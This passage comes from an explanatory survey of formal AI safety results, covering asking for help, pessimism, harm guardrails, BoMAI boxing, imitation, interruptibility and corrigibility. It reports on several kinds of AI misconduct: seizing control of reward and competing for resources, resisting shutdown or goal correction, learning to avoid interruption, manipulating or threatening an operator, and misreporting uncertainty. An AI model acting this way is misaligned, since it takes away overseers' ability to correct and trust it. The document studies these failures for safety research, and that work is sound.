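This assumption isn't enough by itself. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and the interval is divided into 10,000 small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent predict it in another. With $L = 1$, a wrong action causes a catastrophe with probability 1/40,000 on average. If the agent asks for help 1,000 times in a million steps, it learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. In the rest it can only guess, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions and has about a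 1 in 77,000 chance of survival, while the mentor is certain to survive. Plaut and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm that asks for help in a share of steps that tends to zero, the worst-case gap between the mentor's chance of survival and the agent's tends to 1 as $T$ grows.

A guarantee becomes possible if the agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. A class with finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension is simple enough, provided the situations are not too concentrated in a few places. The algorithm uses a standard learning method to propose an action, based on which policies have matched the mentor's answers so far. The agent then checks whether it has seen the mentor take this action in a similar situation, and asks for help if it has not. The learning method keeps mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits the harm each one does.

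If $n$ numbers describe each situation and the agent runs for $T$ steps, the gap between the mentor's chance of survival and the agent's is of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, ignoring logarithms. With $n = 1$ and a million steps, and ignoring all other factors, the gap is about 1 percent and the agent asks for help about 100,000 times. The gap shrinks as the planned lifetime grows because the agent uses that lifetime to set its threshold for asking.

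*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result from survival to reward. Its environments are MDPs that may have infinitely many states and may include actions that cannot be undone. Regret is how much less reward the agent earns than the mentor when each runs separately from the same starting state, so an agent that enters hell when the mentor would have entered heaven loses almost all the reward the mentor would have earned.

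They prove that the same algorithm also has low regret in this sense, because an agent that rarely departs from the mentor's course can lose only a little reward by doing so. If the loss in the survival problem, summed over all steps, is at most $R$, the regret over $T$ steps is at most $(T+1)R$. With $R = 0.001$ and a million steps, the agent loses at most about 1,000 units of reward.

Both the regret and the number of questions are of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, again ignoring logarithms and constants:

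| Numbers describing a state ($n$) | Order of the bound | Value for a million steps | As a share of all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $T^{3/4}$ | 32,000 | 3 percent |
| 3 | $T^{7/8}$ | 178,000 | 18 percent |
| 10 | $T^{21/22}$ | 534,000 | 53 percent |

With ten numbers, the share would fall to 1 percent only after about $10^{44}$ steps. Plaut and colleagues attribute this to the number of questions needed to cover a space of many dimensions, and suggest that data collected beforehand could reduce that number. The mentor need not be optimal, but the theorem compares the agent only with the mentor, so it guarantees little if the mentor is reckless.

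The agent also has to measure exactly how unfamiliar a situation is, which is hard in practice. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the trained agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. Several established methods for detecting unfamiliar situations were no better than choosing levels at random for deciding when the agent should ask for help.

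Plaut also considers whether a misaligned agent would ask for help, and accepts that it would probably misreport its uncertainty. He intends asking for help to be part of training an agent to have the right aims, not a way to catch one with the wrong aims.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Mentee can still walk into a trap because it maximises expected reward, and a small probability of disaster may not outweigh a likely gain. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that plans for the worst case instead. It lists its world-models from most to least probable, and keeps taking models from the top until their total probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$. Write $M_t^\beta$ for this set. The agent follows the policy

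$$\pi_t^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in M_t^\beta} V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}).$$

For example, suppose a delivery robot can drive around a frozen lake or cross the ice.

| World-model | Probability | Value of driving around | Value of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| the ice is firm | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| the ice is firm but slippery | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| the ice breaks | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0 |

An ordinary Bayesian agent expects $0.90\times0.9 + 0.06\times0.7 = 0.852$ from crossing, so it crosses. With $\beta = 0.95$, the pessimistic agent considers only the first two models, because their probabilities add up to 0.96. The worst value of crossing is then 0.7, so this agent crosses too. With $\beta = 0.99$, it considers all three models. The worst value of crossing is then 0, so it drives around.

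The pessimistic agent also has a mentor. To decide whether to ask the mentor to act, it samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates the value of letting that mentor act in that world. It asks the mentor when this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. Suppose the robot is sure that the mentor would cross, and draws the margin uniformly between 0 and 2. If it samples the firm-ice model, the mentor's value of 0.9 exceeds the robot's worst-case value of 0.6 by 0.3, so the robot asks with probability 15 percent. Averaged over all three models, the probability of asking is about 14 percent. If the mentor crosses safely, the robot rules out the third model. The worst-case value of crossing then rises to 0.7, and the robot crosses by itself from then on.

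Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent does at least as well as the mentor in the limit and asks for help with a probability that tends to zero. As with Mentee, they compare the two from the agent's own position. Their safety theorem adds protection against new kinds of disaster. Let $E$ be any event that a program of limited complexity could recognise. With probability at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

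the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, over its whole life. Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true environment, and $c_E$ depends on the event.

The proof uses an environment $\mu_E$ that is identical to the true environment $\mu$ until $E$ happens and gives no reward afterwards. The agent's class contains $\mu_E$, and $c_E$ is its prior weight divided by $w(\mu)$. Their predictions match until $E$ happens, so the ratio of their weights stays at $c_E$ until then. The probability that the true environment's weight ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1 percent, so if $\beta$ is close enough to 1, $\mu_E$ probably stays in the set of models the agent considers. Causing $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent chooses something else. If every option has a worst-case value of zero, it asks the mentor.

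The designer doesn't need to describe $E$ or even think of it, but the necessary pessimism can be extreme. With $w(\mu) = 0.01$ and $c_E = 0.001$, 99 percent confidence requires $\beta = 0.9999999$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true environment has gained weight before the agent takes over. The bound covers only one event at a time, and an event that takes a long program to describe may have a very small $c_E$. The bound also applies to welcome events, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably never be the first to do something useful.

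A pessimistic agent can improve on its mentor rather than just copy it. Suppose heads earns 1, tails earns 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time for any value of $\beta$. It improves on the mentor by more often choosing the better of the things that have already happened.

### A bound on the probability of harm

A similar idea can protect people from an agent that isn't cautious itself. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a separate guardrail that estimates how likely each proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The true probability is unknown, so they look for an upper bound on it.

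The guardrail ranks its theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose the true theory has prior probability $p$ and $\alpha < \delta p$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest estimate from the theories kept, at any time and for any action. This holds even if the data depend on the agent's earlier actions.

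On the frozen lake, the average probability of harm from crossing is 4 percent, so a guardrail that blocks actions whose average probability of harm is above 5 percent would let the robot cross. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the cautious guardrail keeps the theory that the ice will break, so it blocks the crossing, but with $\alpha = 0.05$ it drops that theory and allows the crossing.

If the data are independent samples from a fixed distribution, the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm is guaranteed to give an upper bound after some unspecified number of observations.

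Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on ten slot machines that exploded if a payout was too high, to imitate a conflict between profit and safety. There were 1,024 equally likely theories, so 90 percent confidence in the bound requires $\alpha$ below about 0.0001. Over 10,000 episodes, guardrails with $\alpha$ near zero blocked almost every action, which prevented most explosions but left the agent with little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, they rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. Nobody has proved a limit on how often such a guardrail blocks harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

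The records of harm can also mislead the guardrail. The theories "harm occurred" and "the system recorded harm" make the same predictions while the recording system works. If the recording system fails, the data favour the second theory. With a small enough $\alpha$, the guardrail probably keeps both theories until the first failure, so it can block the first attempt to tamper with the records, provided the first theory counts tampering as harm.

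### Caution without a mentor

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) replace the mentor with a safe way to do nothing. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows a policy it learned earlier. That policy can earn at most 1 but lose any amount. It earns a positive reward in the most familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance from there. With $L = 1$ and a reward of 0.5 in the familiar situation, the policy earns at least 0.2 at a distance of 0.3, but it might lose 1.5 at a distance of 2.

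The agent experiments only within a trusted distance, which grows with its planned lifetime, and abstains wherever the evidence already shows that acting is harmful. If the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, its regret is sublinear, although the bound worsens exponentially with the number of features. Some caution is necessary, because an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret if very distant situations are common enough. But if every situation's distance equals the planned lifetime, no agent can have sublinear regret, because it can't learn whether acting is good without risking a loss as large as its total possible gain.

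A pessimistic agent that considers both worlds can't choose between the mirrored doors by caution alone, so it asks its mentor. If the mentor picks the wrong door, the agent ends up in hell without having caused the disaster itself, and the theorem still holds. The prior matters just as much, because a robot whose prior gives no weight to the ice breaking will cross the lake at every value of $\beta$.

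## Can an agent be guaranteed not to seize control of its reward?

An agent can avoid every accident while it learns and still try to take control of whatever produces its reward. Nobody has proved that an agent maximising long-run reward over a broad environment class will refrain from this, and there is a serious argument that a capable one would try. A narrower proof covers BoMAI, an agent that works in a sealed room and counts only the reward it earns before the door opens. If an unproven assumption about memory holds, BoMAI very probably ends up with no incentive to influence the outside world. Agents that imitate a person avoid the problem because they have no reward to seize, but nothing in their objective favours outperforming that person.

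### Two explanations of the same reward

The theory treats reward as a number that the environment returns. In a real machine, a physical process produces this number, and an agent may be able to interfere with that process. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that the reward function is a computer program, which an agent could alter. An agent could also manipulate the human feedback that designers use to train that program.

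Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, explain why AIXI would consider seizing control of its reward. AIXI's hypothesis class contains every computable hypothesis, including "I receive reward according to which key is pressed on a certain computer". This hypothesis is true, so the evidence will probably come to favour it. If some plan would then give AIXI lasting control of the key, that plan has a higher expected reward than doing the task.

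The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* uses a magic box to illustrate the problem. The box displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent can suppose that its reward equals the number on the box or the number the camera reads. As with the closed door, everything it has seen so far fits both hypotheses. The agent could test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

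Suppose the box shows 0.6, the discount is $0.99^t$, and the agent loses one step's reward by running the test. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent can get a reward of 1 at every later step. If the agent gives that hypothesis probability $p$, the test has value $0.99\,(p + 0.6(1-p))$, which exceeds the 0.6 from not testing once $p$ is above about 1.5 percent. If the agent loses ten steps' reward, $p$ must be above about 16 percent. A successful test refutes the box hypothesis, and from then on the agent maximises what the camera sees.

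### From the camera to a takeover

In 2022 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne developed this example into a general argument. An agent that wants the camera to see a 1 forever can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids or from people who want to remove the paper. It would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth. They conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably leave too little energy for anyone to survive.

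This is an argument about what is likely, not a theorem. It has six assumptions, and each suggests a kind of agent or setting to which the argument might not apply:

| Assumption | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does | systems that never try to explain where reward comes from |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | pessimistic agents, which may refuse a risky test |
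| Its prior has no strong bias against the camera hypothesis | a chess program that has only ever seen chessboards |
| Testing the hypotheses costs little | agents that count only the next few rewards |
| If no theoretical argument rules out a feat, an agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve it | an agent in a sealed room |
| A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker opponent if winning is possible | agents no more capable than people |

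Some alignment researchers doubt that a system trained by reinforcement learning would try to maximise reward. Training reinforces whatever behaviour led to reward, which might produce a system that aims to win at chess and is indifferent to the reward signal. Similarly, a monk can understand that a drug would feel better than meditation and still refuse it. Defenders of the argument reply that some tasks require an agent to pursue reward deliberately. For example, an agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games has to work out what each game rewards. This shows that a capable agent must be able to treat reward as evidence of success, but not that it would choose the camera over the box once the two differ.

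The objection does not apply to AIXI, which maximises observed reward by definition. But even AIXI might not run the test. In the example, it will not if its prior gives the camera hypothesis a probability below 1.5 percent. A dogmatic prior can also prevent the test by making AIXI expect punishment for any experiment.

### When the agent cannot trust its reward

Suppose designers instead build an agent to pursue the true reward and to treat the observed reward only as evidence. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study whether such an agent can succeed. Their model is a finite MDP with a true reward $\dot R(s)$ in each state $s$ and a corruption function $C_s$ that determines what the agent observes:

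$$\hat R(s) = C_s\bigl(\dot R(s)\bigr).$$

Regret counts only true reward. One of their examples is a household robot that gets the maximum observed reward by standing in the shower, where water short-circuits its sensor. Suppose it can also bake cakes, for an observed reward of 0.7. At least two worlds fit these observations:

| Activity | Observed reward | True reward in world A | True reward in world B |
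|---|---|---|---|
| standing in the shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| baking cakes | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Whatever the robot does, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step. The best possible rewards add up to 1.7, so its losses add up to 0.7. It therefore loses at least 0.35 per step in one of the worlds, compared with 0.7 for the worst policy.

Everitt and colleagues' *no-free-lunch theorem* generalises this example. If the class contains every reward function and every corruption function, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image in which every true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption changes so that the observations stay the same. No policy can do well in both worlds, as with the mirrored doors, but here the agent never finds out which world it was in.

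Bayesian agents can fail even in much easier environments. Everitt and colleagues describe a class without traps, in which the agent can stay in any state, most states have a fairly high reward, and at most two states are corrupt. With 100 states that might be corrupt, an agent that maximises observed reward loses 0.99 reward per step in the worst case. So does an agent that maximises its estimate of the true reward, for almost any prior. After visiting every state, this agent settles in one. With two corrupt states, another world in the class can produce the same observations even though that state has the lowest true reward, 0.01, and a different state has a reward of 1.

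It helps if the agent can get information about a state's reward from outside that state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward for standing in the shower only while it stands there, so the faulty sensor is its only evidence. With *decoupled* feedback, it can learn about the shower from elsewhere. For example, a person might evaluate a description of the situation, or the agent might watch what a supervisor chooses to do.

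Suppose at most $q$ states distort the feedback the agent receives in them. If the agent can check each state's reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ states, it can learn the true reward function in a finite expected time. With $q=2$, checking from five states is enough, because at least three of them report the correct reward. A Bayesian agent that maximises true reward then has sublinear regret. The proof bounds the learning time at $4D\,A^{2D}S^3$ steps, where $D$ is the diameter, $A$ the number of actions and $S$ the number of states. For $D=10$, $A=5$ and $S=20$, that is about $3\times10^{19}$ steps. The bound is this large because the proof assumes the agent explores at random.

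The theorem also assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on which state it is asking about. A supervisor who always overrates clean-looking rooms would violate this assumption by giving the same wrong answer wherever the agent is. If the agent can permanently tamper with all its sources of feedback, far more than $q$ states become corrupt.

Everitt and colleagues also consider limiting how hard the agent optimises. A *quantiliser* picks at random among options with high observed reward instead of taking the best one. If 50 states have a high observed reward and two of them are corrupt, the agent has only a 4 percent chance of picking a corrupt one. This helps only when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

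### BoMAI

Another approach is to let the agent maximise observed reward but remove its reason to interfere with the outside world. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) takes this approach with an agent called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door opens, and its remaining steps give a reward of 0.

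BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise reward in the current episode only. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all the reward that counts. The short horizon also makes experiments less attractive. If only ten steps count in the camera example, leaving the box alone earns 6 in total, while an agent that spends five steps covering the camera, with no reward during those steps, can earn at most 5.

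This reasoning has a gap, because a computer's memory can change after the operator leaves. BoMAI might model its reward as the number the memory eventually contains, rather than the number the operator typed. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later alters the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit all the data.

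#### The penalty on memory

Cohen and colleagues address this through the prior. Each of BoMAI's world-models is a program that works in two phases. During an episode, it outputs observations and rewards but can use only a limited amount of memory. Between episodes, it has unlimited memory but can output nothing. A model can therefore pause its simulation of the outside world during an episode and update it afterwards. But if an episode's rewards depend on what the agent's actions cause outside, the model has to simulate those events during the episode, in its limited memory.

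The prior weight of a model contains the factor $\beta^{\text{space}}$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1 and "space" is the memory available during an episode. With $\beta = 0.1$, ten extra memory cells make the prior weight ten billion times smaller. The 2019 version counted only cells on the memory tape, but the 2021 version also counts the program's internal states, since doubling their number is equivalent to adding a cell.

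#### The theorem and its premises

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model *benign* if the rewards it predicts for an episode correspond to something in the real world that does not depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in that episode. An agent that plans with such a model sees no benefit in changing the outside world, which is what they mean by *unambitious*. The theorem states that

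$$\lim_{\beta\to 0}\; P\bigl(\text{from some episode on, BoMAI always plans with a benign model}\bigr)=1.$$

BoMAI plans with whichever world-model is currently the most probable, and the proof combines three facts about that model:

1. **It becomes accurate.** With probability 1, its predictions about BoMAI's own behaviour eventually come within any chosen distance of the truth. This follows from realizability.
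2. **It does not use too much memory.** If $\beta$ is small enough, the chosen model eventually uses no more memory than the true one, with probability close to 1. This follows from realizability and the memory penalty.
3. **Accurate models that are not benign need more memory than the true model.** This is the *space requirements assumption*, which nobody has proved.

A model with the first two properties must be benign, because otherwise it would contradict the assumption.

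Realizability is as demanding an assumption for BoMAI as for AIXI, because BoMAI's model class has to include an exact model of the room and of the world that shapes the operator between episodes. If the class lacks such a model, the most probable model may never become accurate.

The memory step depends on a value of $\beta$ that nobody knows how to calculate. If all the models larger than the true one together have one hundredth of its prior weight, the probability that BoMAI keeps returning to them is at most about 1 percent. A smaller $\beta$ lowers this probability, but it also makes the true model less probable at the start. If the true model needs 1,000 cells, lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces its prior weight by a factor of roughly $10^{1000}$, so BoMAI may take far longer to learn.

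The space requirements assumption is plausible because modelling the room and the outside world together should take more memory than modelling the room alone. It would fail if some compact but strange model predicted everything BoMAI normally sees while being wrong about actions it never takes. Cohen and colleagues offer preliminary evidence from OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments for reinforcement learning. For each environment, they took the smallest neural network among those that scored above the median. The width of its largest layer ranged from 8 units, for a task whose state consists of 3 numbers, to 1,600 for a task with 24. This evidence is weak because another task with 24 numbers needed only 400 units, and because none of the comparisons adds an outside world to an existing environment, which is the case the assumption is about.

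The guarantee also depends on a physical set-up in which no information leaves the room and nobody tampers with the computer. Cohen and colleagues propose a glass chamber surrounded by a near-vacuum and then by concrete, which they think a country or a large company could afford.

The theorem does not bound how long BoMAI takes to become unambitious. Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn early that it gets no more reward once the door opens, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. They describe this argument as informal.

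#### What BoMAI can do, and what it may still do

Like Mentee, BoMAI explores only through a human mentor, who controls whole episodes, and in the limit it does at least as well as the mentor. If $p_i$ is the probability that the mentor controls episode $i$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i p_i^2\right]\le \frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)},$$

where $\eta$ is an exploration constant, $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ is the entropy of the prior, and $w(\pi^h)$ and $w(\mu)$ are the prior weights of the mentor's true policy and the true environment. With $\eta=1$, an entropy of 10 and both weights equal to 0.01, the bound is 100,000. The probability that the mentor takes over is then 10 percent or more in at most ten million episodes on average. The factor of $10^{1000}$ from a smaller $\beta$ would multiply this number as well.

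Even with a benign model, BoMAI can manipulate the operator inside the room, because it gets its reward for answers the operator finds convincing, correct or not. Cohen and colleagues consider such deception tolerable because people can discover it and try again. They suggest asking BoMAI in a later episode for the best argument against its own proposal, or putting two agents in the room to debate each other. BoMAI could also threaten to cause harm outside the room unless it gets a high reward, but it can act there only through the operator, who can prevent the harm by doing nothing after leaving.

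### Imitation instead of reward

An agent that only imitates a person has no reward to seize. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) proves guarantees for an imitator that learns from a human demonstrator while acting in environments that may contain traps. Like the cautious guardrail of Bengio and colleagues, the imitator keeps every sufficiently probable hypothesis, in this case about the demonstrator's policy. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to that action, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

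For example, suppose two hypotheses about a driver remain:

| | Brakes | Swerves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| hypothesis 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| hypothesis 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |
| imitator's own choice | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The imitator asks the driver in the remaining 20 percent of cases. If the driver's true policy is among the hypotheses the imitator keeps, the imitator never chooses an action on its own more often than the driver would take it. With high probability, it comes to behave like the driver and asks less and less often.

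The theorem also covers the consequences of actions. An event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in control remains unlikely with the imitator in control. The guarantee is looser than it might appear from the table, because asking for help adds a little to the probability of each action. If hypothesis 1 is true, the car swerves in $0.1 + 0.2\times0.1 = 12$ percent of cases instead of 10. Such differences can accumulate over a long life.

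The guarantee makes the agent only as safe as the demonstrator. It also requires the environment to be *fair*, meaning that an action has the same effect whoever chose it. If other drivers give way to a person but not to a machine, identical driving can lead to different accidents.

### Staying close to an imitator

Developers of language models often try to combine the two approaches by training a model to imitate human text, then training it to earn reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitator. The penalty is usually proportional to the KL divergence between the two policies. An agent that really stayed close to a trusted person's policy would have a strong guarantee. If the total KL divergence were 0.02, for instance, the probability of any event would differ by at most 10 percentage points between the agent's policy and the person's.

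But the agent stays close to a learned imitator, not to the person. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proves that this can fail if the imitator is Bayesian. A Bayesian imitator never completely rules out strange hypotheses, such as "the person behaves normally until a certain new situation arises, and then does whatever earns the most reward". No data from before that situation can refute this hypothesis.

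Suppose the hypothesis still has a probability of one in a million when the new situation arises. By dominance, an agent that follows the hypothesis from then on diverges from the imitator by at most $\ln 10^6$, or about 13.8, in total, however long it acts. If the real person would take each of these actions with probability 1/1,000, the divergence from the person's policy grows by about 6.9 at every step and reaches about 690 after 100 steps. The penalty therefore measures only a small part of the agent's divergence from the person's policy.

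As a remedy, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proposes measuring the divergence from the pessimistic imitator, the one that asks for help, and summarises the new rule as "Don't do anything I might never do". If this imitator has kept the true hypothesis, it gives no action a higher probability than the person does, so the penalty is at least as large as one measured against the person.

This protection can penalize every option the agent has. The imitator's probabilities for the driver add up to only 0.8, so even the closest policy has a divergence of $\ln(1/0.8)$, about 0.22, at every such step. If the remaining hypotheses disagree completely about what the person would do, every action has a probability of zero and the penalty is infinite. The agent then has to ask, so people may have to supervise it indefinitely.

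## Can an agent be guaranteed to accept shutdown and correction?

Nobody has proved that a capable agent will accept shutdown and correction across a broad class of environments. One reason is that two requirements conflict. An agent should keep the goals its designers gave it, even if it learns to rewrite its own code, but it should also let the designers change those goals or switch it off. Theorists have proved that, in general environments, some agents keep their goals and interruptions need not distort what an agent learns. But their theorems about agents that willingly accept shutdown hold only in small games or under conditions that are hard to meet.

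### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied when an agent will keep its goals. Their agent has a *utility function*, which gives every history a number between 0 and 1. Reward is a special case. At each step the agent makes an ordinary move and also chooses the utility function it will have from the next step on. Whether it wants to change its utility function depends on how it values the future:

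- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have then.
- An *ignorant* agent judges by its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
- A *realistic* agent judges by its present utility function and correctly predicts how its modified self will act.

One of their examples is a chess program that finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose its chess now earns 0.6 per step under the original function, and would earn only 0.1 under that same function if the program stopped trying to play well. With a discount factor of 0.9, the weights of all future steps add up to 10.

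| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| realistic | 6 | 1 |

Everitt and colleagues prove general results about three kinds of agents that can modify themselves. A hedonistic agent always does best by adopting a utility function that returns 1. An ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself, so it may ruin itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its goals. If its first policy is optimal by its original utility function, every policy it later adopts is also optimal by that function.

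The theorem doesn't assume that the environment is an MDP or free of traps. But "optimal" here means optimal under the agent's own beliefs, and the theorem assumes the agent knows what each modification would do to it. The guarantee is also on-policy, so a later policy may act badly after histories that never occur. And it protects only the utility function, so the agent may still tamper with the observations that function takes as input.

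The calculation that stops the realistic agent from changing its goals also gives it a reason to stop people from changing them. Suppose the designers try to give the chess program a new utility function that rewards teaching beginners instead of winning. Its present function assigns a value of about 1 to this change and 6 to staying as it is, so the program will resist. Everitt and colleagues point this out, and add that a realistic agent may switch off its own exploration, because exploring usually lowers expected utility. The long-run guarantees for agents such as Thompson sampling depend on exploration, so an agent that can rewrite itself may lose them.

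### Interruptions that do not distort learning

A learning agent can learn to avoid interruptions even if it has no concept of a shutdown button. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can either sort boxes in a warehouse or do the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. The robot loses reward each time, so it may learn to stay indoors.

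They treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's policy instead of an event in its environment. After history $h$, the robot chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid h)+\bigl(1-\theta_t I(h)\bigr)\,\pi(a\mid h).$$

Here $\pi$ is the robot's own policy, $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the policy that people impose on it, and $I(h)$ indicates whether the history calls for an interruption, for instance because someone has pressed the button. $\theta_t$ is the probability that the robot then obeys. This probability has to start below 1 because constant interruptions could prevent the robot from exploring. An agent is *safely interruptible* if $\theta_t$ can rise to 1 while its own policy still becomes asymptotically optimal for the task without interruptions.

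Two standard learning algorithms differ in this respect. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table $Q(s,a)$ of the estimated value of each action in each state. After a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ with reward $r$, they move the estimate towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{t+1}).$$

Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state, while Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes next, even if a person forced it.

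Suppose sorting earns 0.6 per step, carrying earns 1 per step, and the walk outside takes one step without reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, sorting forever is worth 6 and going outside is worth $0.9\times10=9$. Now suppose a person brings the robot back inside on half of all steps outdoors, and the robot earns nothing on those steps. Q-learning still values going outside at 9, because carrying boxes is the best action there. Sarsa includes the forced returns in its estimate and values going outside at only about 5.2, so a robot using Sarsa stays indoors.

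Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense if the agent keeps exploring and the MDP is finite, with every state reachable from every other. Sarsa is not safely interruptible even in the weak sense. They fix this by updating the table with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action forced by the interruption.

They also prove that a modified version of Lattimore and Hutter's agent, which explores in random bursts, is weakly safely interruptible in all deterministic computable environments. Like the original, this agent is not computable. The proof uses $\theta_t = 1-1/\log(t+1)$, so the agent obeys the button 93 percent of the time at step one million and reaches 99 percent only after about $10^{43}$ steps. The agent chooses at random whether to obey, independently at each step, so if the button were held down for two steps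 around step one million, it would disobey on both only about 0.5 percent of the time.

Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether algorithms that adjust a policy directly, without estimating values, can also be made safe. They also assume that the designers chose the right reward. Even with the right reward, a safely interruptible agent has no reason to protect the button used to interrupt it. It learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so if the quickest way to a box is to drive over the button's cable, it will.

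### Compensating the agent for shutdown

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI watched by someone with a finger on a detonator. The AI has a reason to seize the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to whether the explosion happens.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned this idea into a formal problem. They call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with people who try to correct it, and they list five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button:

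1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It does not try to prevent the press.
3. It does not try to cause the press.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

In their model, the agent acts once, people either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The simplest design gives the agent its normal utility $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and another utility $U_S$, which rewards shutting down, if somebody does. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and the chance of a press is 50 percent. By giving up 1 unit of normal utility, the agent can lower that chance to 10 percent or raise it to 90 percent.

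| Value of shutting down | Do nothing | Prevent the press | Cause the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | **8.3** | 2.7 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

An agent resists shutdown if it values shutdown too little and seeks it if it values it too much. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) argues for deliberately building agents that seek shutdown, because an AI that escaped human control would then shut itself down and harm nobody. Soares and colleagues object that if such an agent could not reach its own shutdown button, it might do harm to make people press it. Goldstein argues that this problem is not so serious.

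No fixed value of shutdown works for long, because the agent's prospects change. If it wins a lottery, normal operation becomes worth more than shutdown, and it starts to resist. *Utility indifference* therefore adjusts the value of shutdown for each first action $a_1$. If someone presses the button, the agent gets $U_S + f(a_1)$, where

$$f(a_1)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press};a_1]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{press};a_1].$$

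The agent then expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that it shuts down after a press, and that it will not give up any utility just to make a press more or less likely. Until the button is pressed, it acts exactly like an ordinary agent that believes nobody will press it.

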